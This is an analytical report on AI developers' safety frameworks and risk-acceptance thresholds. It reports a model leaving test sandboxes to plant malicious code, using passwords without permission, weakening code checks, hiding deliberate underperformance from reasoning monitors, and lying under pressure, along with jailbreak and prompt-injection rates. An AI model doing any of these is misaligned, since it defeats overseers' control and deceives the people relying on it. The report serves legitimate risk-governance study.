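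OpenAI based Astra's biological rating on much more exact figures. It ran four tests of whether the model was nearing the Critical level. In one, the model had to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. OpenAI set the cut-off at 0.75 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.45. Astra also scored below the cut-offs on the other three tests, so OpenAI rated it High. The company admits that setting such cut-offs is difficult. They also apply to skill at a laboratory prediction, which is several steps removed from the probability of anyone dying.

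### How OpenAI justified the release

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause a cyber catastrophe: a malicious user might exploit its skills, or the model might do something harmful that nobody had asked for. The scenarios included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". OpenAI gave a rough severity for the last scenario but published no likelihood for any of them.

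To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse, added automated monitors that block dangerous answers, and reserved the most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. It expects that some universal jailbreaks (tricks that defeat the safeguards on many kinds of request) will always exist, and aims to make finding them take "considerable time and effort". Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

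It addressed the risk of harm that no user requested mainly with evidence that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of its main results are comparisons of this kind.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused hacking requests disguised by jailbreaks | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to get round a warning in mostly low-stakes office tasks | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked off-limits systems during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
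| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The last row, about 1 flag in 1,600 tasks for Astra, comes close to a measured likelihood. But the flagged actions, such as using a password without permission or weakening a check on new code, are far less serious than the severe harm the framework addresses, and the test provides no way to estimate the likelihood of that harm from the rate of flags.

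An improvement on the previous model also doesn't show that the risk has fallen, because Astra is much better at hacking. Suppose it takes unauthorised actions half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but each one is ten times as likely to end in disaster. The risk would be five times as high (0.5 × 10). Nobody has published the real figures. OpenAI clearly recognised the problem, since it added monitoring that it had not thought necessary for earlier public releases, but its comparisons don't show whether the extra protection offsets the extra capability.

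Outside testers gave further reasons for caution. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, the model went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so it might behave better in a real one. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of such suspicion in 41% to 51% of its samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

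OpenAI states in one sentence that its internal Safeguards Report informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's determination that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". Under the framework, that report should assess the residual risk, but the public summary does not rate it, even in words. Anthropic's rating of "very low" is vague, but readers can at least notice if it changes to "low".

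### An unstated limit on losing sight of the model's reasoning

Astra writes out a chain of thought, a running record of its reasoning, before it answers or acts. Automated monitors read this record for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI found that these monitors work considerably less well on Astra than on earlier models, because Astra writes less and has more control over the content.

In one set of tests, researchers told models to follow odd constraints in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. In another set, they told each model to deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform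 secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Monitors that also see the model's actions are much better at catching sabotage. In a test where researchers told Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems, a specialised monitor with full access caught almost all of the sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI uses sometimes failed to rate the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team. The researchers had ordered the bad behaviour in most of these tests, so the results reflect Astra's capabilities rather than its tendencies.

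Secret underperformance matters for the whole framework because the safeguards a model needs depend on its capability test results. A model that could hide its skill at virus design would still be rated High, even if its real skill warranted a higher rating. There is no sign that Astra did this. But OpenAI's confidence that it did not has to come from evidence about the model's general honesty, and Apollo thought that evidence weak.

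OpenAI released Astra anyway, saying it was "confident in still deploying this model" because Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions. It also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations.

This is the beginning of a risk-acceptance criterion. It concerns a safeguard, is meant to hold for later models, and implies that some future model could fail. But OpenAI did not publish the limit or name the measurement it applies to. There were many possible measurements, including the share of secret underperformance that a monitor catches. A limit of 50% on that test would already have ruled out Astra. The exception is also broad, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a new method was convincing. The company planned to explain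 more in the following months.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The framework centers on critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. Staff set these levels by tracing how a model might contribute to severe harm and looking for the minimum capability it would need to do so. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

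Google DeepMind tests for these levels with early-warning evaluations. It sets an alert threshold below the critical level so that it has time to prepare before a model gets there. In 2024 it aimed to repeat the evaluations whenever effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) had grown sixfold, and after every three months of further training on a finished model. If a model reached the alert threshold, the company would draw up a plan of safeguards that took account of the overall balance of benefits and risks.

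The second version, from February 2025, added a procedure for release. If a model reaches a critical capability level for misuse, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the model safe enough to deploy. A corporate governance body must find the argument adequate before general release. Google DeepMind also warned that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones, and that its own adoption might depend on theirs. OpenAI's clause on competitors, published two months later, was narrower because it came with conditions.

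In the third version, from September 2025, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation and extended safety cases to some large-scale uses of models inside the company. It also came closer to the language of risk, describing its assessments as ending in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. It defined several critical levels by whether a model's help would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so in principle these definitions include both components of risk, but they give no figure for either. A 1 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to 10 expected deaths, and a reader cannot tell whether Google DeepMind would treat them alike or would consider 10 expected deaths too many.

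### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lawmakers' complaint

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an experimental model. In a later technical report, it concluded that the model had reached none of the critical levels. But the model had passed the alert threshold for the first level of cyber capability. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

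This is how the design should work, but it also shows how much depends on the capability finding. A model below every critical level doesn't need a safety case, so nobody has to argue in one that its remaining risk is acceptable. Google reached the same finding for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a summary of the model's testing and limits, about three weeks after people could first use the model, and the first version gave little detail on safety. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They argued that calling a publicly available model experimental did not excuse the delay. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security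 Institute and other outside testers.

Google had a defence in the wording of the Seoul commitments, because the companies promised to be open about how they carry them out but set no deadline for reporting on a particular model. The lawmakers had the better argument about what the commitments are meant to achieve. To judge whether a company has kept risk within its own thresholds, people need the test results by the time it releases the model.

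### Who decides, and by what standard

Both companies decide internally whether to accept the residual risk. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, and a board committee can overturn it. Google DeepMind's framework is less specific, referring to an appropriate governance body without identifying a person outsiders could hold responsible. However, that body must approve the safety case before general release, whereas OpenAI's leadership can proceed without its advisory group.

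The standards also differ. OpenAI asks whether safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk, and lets the danger from other companies' models influence the answer. Google DeepMind asks whether a written argument shows that the risk is acceptable. A written argument is easier to challenge because critics can find the weak step, as METR did with Anthropic's report on automated research. However, critics need the argument to be published, and Google DeepMind's framework does not require the company to publish its safety cases.

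## Meta and xAI: thresholds set by outcomes and by test scores

Meta starts from the harm it wants to prevent and works back to the model, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind start from what a model can do. xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models, set maximum scores on two tests and called them its "risk acceptance criteria". Meta added test scores in April 2026, and xAI dropped its two limits in June 2026.

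### From a catastrophe back to a model

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. Meta started with a list of catastrophic outcomes, described "threat scenarios" that could lead to each one, and identified the capabilities a model would need in order to contribute to those scenarios. A model met the threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario.

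Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this document on 7 April 2026 and kept the method. One outcome on its list is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, a small cell of them learns enough science to complete a complex laboratory procedure. A model could help by summarising technical material for non-experts, so Meta's staff design tests of that ability.

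Meta argues for this order because catastrophes change less than capabilities do, so thresholds tied to catastrophes should last longer. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, adds that the approach suits technology with both good and bad uses. The association's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes outcome-based thresholds as "effective proxies of risk".

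A risk level combines severity and likelihood. Meta's outcomes describe severity, but only loosely. Its cyber outcomes involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", but Meta gives no figures, whereas OpenAI's definition of severe harm does. Meta does not state a likelihood. It requires a scenario to be plausible, which means only that staff can trace a causal path to the catastrophe.

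### More dangerous than what?

Meta's "uniquely enable" criterion is a test of marginal risk. Meta defines a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor" in an outcome, and a model is hardly essential if an attacker could do as well with a textbook or a competitor's model. Meta also restricts its list to "net new" outcomes, which nobody can currently bring about at the described scale, cost or skill level without general-purpose AI.

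A model can add a lot of risk without making anything new possible. The hypothetical developer's model made each attack ten times as likely to succeed, but such attacks were already possible, so on a strict reading the model didn't uniquely enable them. Meta could answer that the model made them possible for less skilled people, which would count as new. The result depends on how narrowly Meta's staff describe the scenario.

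Meta also uses two baselines. Its "net new" criterion excludes general-purpose AI from the comparison, and its cyber scenarios compare costs with what would be feasible without frontier AI. But in Meta's definition of an uplift study, an experiment on how much a model helps people, the comparison group may use "existing AI models". Suppose novices complete 3 of 10 laboratory steps with a search engine, 6 with a competitor's model and 7 with Meta's. Meta's model adds four steps by the first baseline and one by the second. The first baseline protects better against a gradual build-up of risk across the industry, but Meta does not specify which one takes precedence.

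### A lower bar with softer consequences

In April 2026 Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as its main test. A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor" in an outcome, so it no longer has to be essential. The new test should cover more models, but Meta also made the consequences for those models less strict.

| Level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
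| Critical | Model would uniquely enable a scenario: stop development if the risk cannot be mitigated | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and the risk cannot be mitigated: "Develop with Mitigations" |
| High | Model helps significantly but enables no scenario: do not release | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario: "Deploy with mitigations" |
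| Moderate or lower | Release | Deploy |

The old distinction between high and critical was slight, because significant help with one skill may be enough for a group that lacks only that skill.

Meta will continue developing a critical model only if tested safeguards reduce the risk to the moderate level or lower, so it would still have to stop if no safeguards could do that. This sets a qualitative ceiling on residual risk, because the model must not be able to contribute substantially to any scenario with its safeguards in place. But "a material factor" could mean one that raises the chance of an attack by a tenth or one that raises it a hundredfold.

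Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level, and either of them can approve a release. Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release. The report will give the risk level before safeguards and the evidence for Meta's rating of the risk that remains.

### When anyone can download the model

Meta has released the weights of many of its models. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* noted that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, intended to make even artificial general intelligence openly available. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, users can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and nobody can recall the copies. The residual risk of an open model is therefore close to its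 risk before safeguards.

Before an open release, Meta assumes that attackers will retrain the model, and it trains the model further in the dangerous subject to find out how capable it could become. The risk level also depends on the planned form of release, so the same model could be rated moderate risk if it stays on Meta's servers and high risk if people can download it. "Deploy with mitigations" would then often mean not publishing the weights, because few other safeguards would still work after publication.

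Open release also affects the baseline, because a published model becomes one of the existing tools with which the next model is compared. If Meta published five models in a row, and each helped novices complete one more step than the last, every uplift study against "existing AI models" could show a gain of one step, although novices had gained five in total.

Meta defends openness by arguing that outside researchers can inspect the models and improve methods for evaluating risk. It also considers a model's benefits when deciding whether to release it, though it concedes that they are hard to quantify and partly a matter of judgement.

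### xAI's two limits

xAI (2025) published a draft framework on 10 February 2025. It applied only to future models "not currently in development", and xAI (2025) repeated this wording in a copy dated 20 February. The company promised an update within three months and missed that deadline, according to *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, a news article from May. The article also relayed a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that xAI had not explained how it would choose and apply safeguards.

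xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July. Fortune (2025) reported the following week that the company had published no safety report for the model and had not answered questions about one. The report and a finished framework came out on 20 August. In the framework, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model:

- It answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
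- It gives dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

xAI came closer to stating a risk level in another passage, where it wrote that it focused on requests posing a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This combines a verbal description of likelihood with a numerical measure of severity. But xAI used it to identify requests that need stronger safeguards, not as a condition for releasing a model. In December, xAI (2025) adopted the definition of catastrophic risk in Californian law, which sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It kept both test limits but added that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark.

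xAI gave reasons for what it tested but none for the figures. It had worked with SecureBio, the RAND research institute and others to identify the critical steps in making a weapon, such as getting round controls on supplies. It chose an honesty test because deception might make a loss of control more likely, and because it considered exact scenarios too speculative to specify. It did not explain why 1 in 20 was acceptable and 1 in 10 was not.

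### What an answer rate of 1 in 20 allows

An answer rate measures how often a model answers a given set of questions. To estimate risk from it, one also has to know who asks such questions, how often they try, and what they can do with an answer.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of answering a restricted question each time it is asked. An attacker who needs one answer and keeps rephrasing the question has a 51% chance of getting it within 14 tries and a 90% chance within 45. An attacker who needs ten different answers and can ask for each only once has about a 1 in 10 trillion chance of getting them all. Real refusals are not random, since a model may always answer some questions and never answer others, but the same 5% score can still go with very different levels of danger.

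The number of attackers also matters, as it did for the hypothetical developer's filters. If 1 in 20 of that developer's 50 groups got the model's full help, the model would raise the annual chance of a catastrophe by 0.225 percentage points, over 22 times the developer's limit.

Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on the test questions. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused every dangerous query in one internal biology set. It refused 90.7% of another set, which contained the most severe questions with both good and bad uses, apparently without the filters xAI uses in public versions. If the model were allowed to fail to refuse at most 1 question in 20, it would pass on the first set and fail on the second.

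It is unclear whether earlier models met the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the filter that screens incoming questions missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the restricted chemistry questions. When the questions came with text designed to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. xAI had not specified whether its limit applied to such attacks. The rate for the whole system could be lower, because the model might refuse some questions that the filter misses, but the card does not include that rate.

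While testing Grok 4.1, xAI found that its earlier refusal results covered only English, although it had presented them as multilingual. Those results included the scores in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which reported that the model answered at most 1% of a broad set of harmful requests. Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% of that set in six languages. On its *Grok 4* page, Microsoft reported that its own tests had found the model less aligned than other models it sold directly, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

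### Lying less than half the time

MASK has 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation where lying would be useful, ask separately what it believes, and compare the answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it.

| Model | Dishonest answers | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 43% | Original |
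| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Original |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 27% | Modified |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 1.9% | Regraded so that obvious role-play does not count as lying |

xAI published the 50% limit on the same day as Grok 4's score of 43%. This doesn't prove that it chose the limit to fit the model, but the limit required no improvement. Grok 4.1 then came within a point of it. With 1,000 questions, chance alone could shift a score of 49% by about three points either way, so the company had left almost no safety margin.

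Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model, failed the test within days of the limit's publication. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, reports the score and indicates that xAI excused it because the model was meant for coding. The commentary objects that the limit contained no exception for particular uses. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also acknowledges that people can use the model for general chat, which further weakens the excuse.

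*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also complains more broadly that both limits are "near-meaningless", since a model could meet them and still be dangerous. It argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. That seems right, because a model that lies when told to play a salesman may not threaten anyone's control over it. MASK would also give an excellent score to a model that lies only about sabotaging its monitors. xAI had not replied when the commentary was reposted about a week later.

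xAI's framework does contain a partial defence. The company conceded that sound tests for loss of control were hard to build, promised to add further limits, and pointed out that the public could watch Grok's behaviour on the social network X. Publishing a number also had a real advantage, because outsiders could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed. Nobody can catch OpenAI failing to "sufficiently minimize" a risk in the same way.

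But limits on two tests leave a company free to accept bad results on others. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model carried out 30% of the malicious tasks in AgentHarm, up from 14% for Grok 4. AgentHarm tests whether models will carry out multi-step tasks involving fraud, cybercrime and similar offences. On a test of whether hidden instructions can hijack a model, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2%. xAI did not report whether Grok 4.20 met its two limits, but wrote that the model, with safeguards, did not pose "significantly more risk than prior generations of models", and that its hacking skills did not exceed the current frontier. These are marginal-risk tests against xAI's older models and its competitors' models.

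### Meta's new scores

Meta refused to sign the EU code, but in April 2026 it too began using the phrase "risk acceptance criteria" for test scores. One example, for models above the moderate level, is a score on BioTIER, a test made up of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. The model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when a typical set of attacks is used to disguise the questions.

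Meta adds that it will not release a high-risk model without "strong additional evidence" that safeguards reduce its risk to moderate, so the threshold scores alone are not enough. It also calls these scores illustrative and may raise them. It gives no reason for choosing 80% or 40%. For an open-weight model, a refusal score is weak evidence of safety because users can train the refusals away.

Meta gives a score of at least 40% on MASK as an example of a threshold for honesty. If the score is the share of questions on which the model does not lie, Meta would tolerate lying on up to 60% of questions, more than xAI did. Meta's limit applies only to models that have reached certain capabilities, such as completing software tasks that take a professional two hours.

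Meta makes better use of a score in its cyber tests. If a model solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten tries at each challenge, Meta rates it moderate or lower. A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional rating of high, and Meta does not release it in that form until staff have tested it on realistic attacks. Meta uses the score to decide how much more testing a model needs. Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable would require much stronger evidence.

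### The limits disappear

xAI's new framework (2026), which took effect on 30 June 2026, contains neither of the two limits. xAI had signed only the safety chapter of the EU code, and the framework follows that chapter closely. The company commits to estimating the probability and severity of harm, applying acceptance criteria with safety margins, reviewing "risk tiers" for each kind of risk, and going ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The framework does not describe any tier or give the size of any margin.

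In August, the Grok 4.6 card stated that xAI's framework defines "safety thresholds" for knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and that the model was below them. The published framework gives no values for these thresholds. They may be in a version that xAI has given to the AI Office, since the code only requires companies to publish a summary. Readers of the public documents could compare Grok 4.1's 49% with a limit of 50%, but they have no limit to use for Grok 4.6.

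## The other Seoul signatories, and comparative scorings of the frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are five of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Seven other signatories have also published frameworks, and two of these, Nvidia and Cohere, rate the likelihood of harm as well as its severity. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored all twelve frameworks and found none that stated the maximum risk the company would accept as a combination of probability and severity.

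### Twelve frameworks from 20 companies

The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. The table shows the signatories' status in December 2025, according to METR's list.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published by the summit's opening day | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Published by March 2025 at the latest | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
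| Published between April and December 2025 | None |
| Published only a related document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

METR's list already had the same twelve companies in March 2025, so no company that was a month late at that point was added during the rest of the year. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately from the twelve. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung wrote a safety framework for AI that runs on devices.

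At least two of the six companies without a framework, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), still had not made one public as of 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

None of the Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had published thresholds under the Seoul commitments by December 2025. Zhipu has also signed a set of commitments published by a research institute under China's industry ministry, as have DeepSeek and Alibaba, which did not sign at Seoul. They include a commitment to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". Such a baseline could be a risk-acceptance criterion, but the Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published frameworks of their own. Ziosi and colleagues cite a Chinese proposal for managing these risks, a 2025 framework by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory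 and Concordia AI.

### Nvidia and Cohere rate likelihood

Nvidia calculates risk as "likelihood x severity x observability", where observability concerns how easily anyone would notice the problem. This formula comes closer to measuring an amount of risk than anything in the larger developers' capability thresholds.

Multiplied scores can mislead, though. In an invented example, likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection are each scored from 1 to 5. A trivial error that happens constantly and escapes notice scores 5 × 1 × 5 = 25. Very unlikely, secret help with a pathogen that could kill millions scores 1 × 5 × 5 = 25. A company with a cut-off at 30 would accept both. On this scale, the catastrophe is only five times as severe as the trivial error, when it might be millions of times worse.

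A score also needs a maximum acceptable value before it can serve as a risk-acceptance criterion, and Stelling and colleagues found no company that expressed its limit as a product of severity and probability. They thought Nvidia's scoring was not connected to any scenario of how harm would occur.

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, assesses "the likelihood and severity of potential harms" and publishes grades for both, from low to very high. It grades mostly everyday harms; according to METR, the framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Cohere explicitly leaves out nuclear and radiological risks, and models that copy themselves, because it considers the research on their likelihood too immature.

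That is a coherent reason for not giving a likelihood. But the Seoul commitments were about severe risks, and a company that grades only harms it can estimate with some confidence will tend to leave out the worst ones. METR found no capability thresholds or conditions for halting in Cohere's framework, so even a harm graded "very high" for both likelihood and severity would not clearly stop a release.

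### Capability levels at the other five

Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Magic use capability thresholds. Naver has none, according to METR. The table gives each company's main criterion, and the last column shows where METR, in December 2025, found conditions for halting.

| Company | Main criterion | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A score for likelihood, severity and observability | Development |
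| Cohere | Grades for likelihood and severity | None |
| Microsoft | Four levels of capability, from low to critical | Development and deployment |
| Amazon | Critical capability thresholds in three fields | Deployment |
| G42 | Capability thresholds in two fields | Development and deployment |
| Magic | Illustrative capability levels in four fields | Development |
| Naver | Regular assessment for loss of control and misuse | Deployment |

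Microsoft rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, but it defines these levels by what the model can do and for whom. A model is a medium risk if it gives some help with a known weapon to someone with a doctorate in the field, and a high risk if it gives meaningful help with a known weapon to someone with a science degree. It is a critical risk if it significantly lowers the barriers for people with little skill. More people can misuse the model at each higher level, so the likelihood of harm presumably rises too, but Microsoft does not say by how much. It prefers thresholds in words because they offer "important flexibility".

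Amazon's thresholds describe capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" in weapons, hacking and automated AI research. If a model crosses one, the development team must apply "appropriate safeguards". Amazon is much more specific about protecting its models from theft, with nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards it uses.

G42, an Abu Dhabi company, watches for models that "could facilitate" biological or cyber threats. It matches its capability levels with four levels of protection. At one of these levels, security should make it "highly unlikely" that criminals or a hostile state could obtain the model. This criterion expresses the likelihood of theft in words, but the risk of catastrophe also depends on how likely a thief is to cause one.

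Magic, which develops coding models, describes its capability levels as illustrative. One level is a model that a non-expert could use to make a viable pandemic agent. Magic promised to design detailed tests for such abilities before deploying frontier coding models. METR notes that Magic relies heavily on benchmark scores.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, is most specific about timing. It assesses its models every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Staff would still need a threshold to decide how much danger is too much.

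### METR's list of common elements

METR's survey records whether each of the twelve policies contains each of nine elements. All twelve contain safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights (Naver's does not), nine have capability thresholds, and seven commit the company to testing that would bring out a model's full abilities. When METR first did this survey in August 2024, every policy it studied had capability thresholds, but the share fell as more companies published policies.

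The survey also gives a rough check on clause IV of the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to set out when they would stop both developing and deploying a model. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and for halting development in eight. A year and a half after Seoul, only six of the 20 signatories had both: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two months later, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the general promise.

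METR's survey describes what the policies have in common and does not grade them. Its nine elements do not include a stated risk level, so it does not directly count the companies that have one. It quotes the policies' thresholds at length, and these describe abilities and outcomes but give no numerical probability of harm.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI did look for a stated risk level. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The criteria came from an earlier SaferAI paper, which adapted practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each company received a score on each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (meets the highest possible standard). One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more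 checked all 780 scores for consistency. The scores cover only the frameworks, not model cards or what companies do in practice.

| Company | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 22% |
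| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |

The middle column matters most for risk acceptance. It covers whether a company defines its risk tolerance (the most risk it is willing to accept), turns that into measurable thresholds for capabilities and safeguards, and shows that the safeguards would keep the risk within the tolerance. SaferAI wants companies to publish a tolerance partly so that outsiders can see if a company later relaxes its standards.

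Meta scored 22% for defining a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. No company scored more than 10% for combining severity with probability. OpenAI and Magic received 10% because they define severe harm partly in numbers, and Meta because it hopes the industry will learn to quantify risks and benefits. Almost every company scored 0% for seeking outside advice or public input on how much risk to accept.

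Some of these low scores are still generous. Meta got 75% for describing its tolerance in words, based on its list of catastrophic outcomes. xAI got 50% for its figures of 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. SaferAI's checklist allows a company to express its tolerance as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Both companies had described how bad a harm would be, but neither had said how likely it could be before they would hold back a model.

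Stelling and colleagues write that no company had set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to get round them. This finding is harder to accept, because in August 2025 xAI had set a limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions answered. The Future of Life Institute, which examined the same xAI document, records this limit as a quantitative threshold for the risk left after safeguards. SaferAI may have counted it as a measure of how dangerous the model is. Either reading is possible, since the rate depends on both the model and its filters.

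One of the headline figures also seems to be wrong. SaferAI calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best performer on every criterion. The ceiling was 51% overall and 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, the same as OpenAI's score in that area. That would be right only if no other company beat OpenAI on any criterion there. Yet G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10% for describing the security that dangerous models need, and Meta did better than OpenAI on risk tolerance. The true ceiling for the area must therefore be higher than 28%, and the overall ceiling higher than 51%. Stelling and colleagues infer from the low figure that the industry lacks robust approaches to risk analysis and evaluation. They may be right, but companies could learn more from each other than the figure suggests.

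### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators, four of them on safety frameworks. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June and sent it to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, each deciding how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

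The reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Mistral have no frameworks, but the reviewers graded them too. Alibaba and Zhipu received a D-, with some credit for having dedicated safety teams, and DeepSeek and Mistral received an F.

The reviewers complained that thresholds are "rarely quantitative", which leaves the public unable to tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They recommended that Anthropic adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable and "risk-tiered". They were at least as worried about retreat, writing that all four companies had weakened earlier promises to pause and that a readiness to relax when competitors do encourages a race to the bottom. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as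 capabilities grow* (2026) focused mainly on this retreat.

The evidence sheets reveal more than the grades about the level of risk companies accept. Under "Setting a Risk Tolerance", the entries for the five developers mostly list severities and capability levels. Likelihood appears most clearly in Anthropic's separate compliance framework, where the acceptability of the remaining risk "depends on the scale and probability of harm". Anthropic names both parts of a risk level there, but it judges acceptability by reviewing tiers, whose thresholds the institute describes as qualitative and based on capability.

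xAI's D is a useful warning against treating numbers as sufficient. At the time it had the plainest numerical limits of any of the five, and it finished one step above two companies with no framework at all. The reviewers called its thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about release. xAI dropped both limits on 30 June, after the evidence closed and before the index came out, so the grade applies to a framework that it had already replaced. The same is true of Anthropic's scores in both studies. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of its policy and the Future of Life Institute version 3.2.

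### How much depends on the scorers

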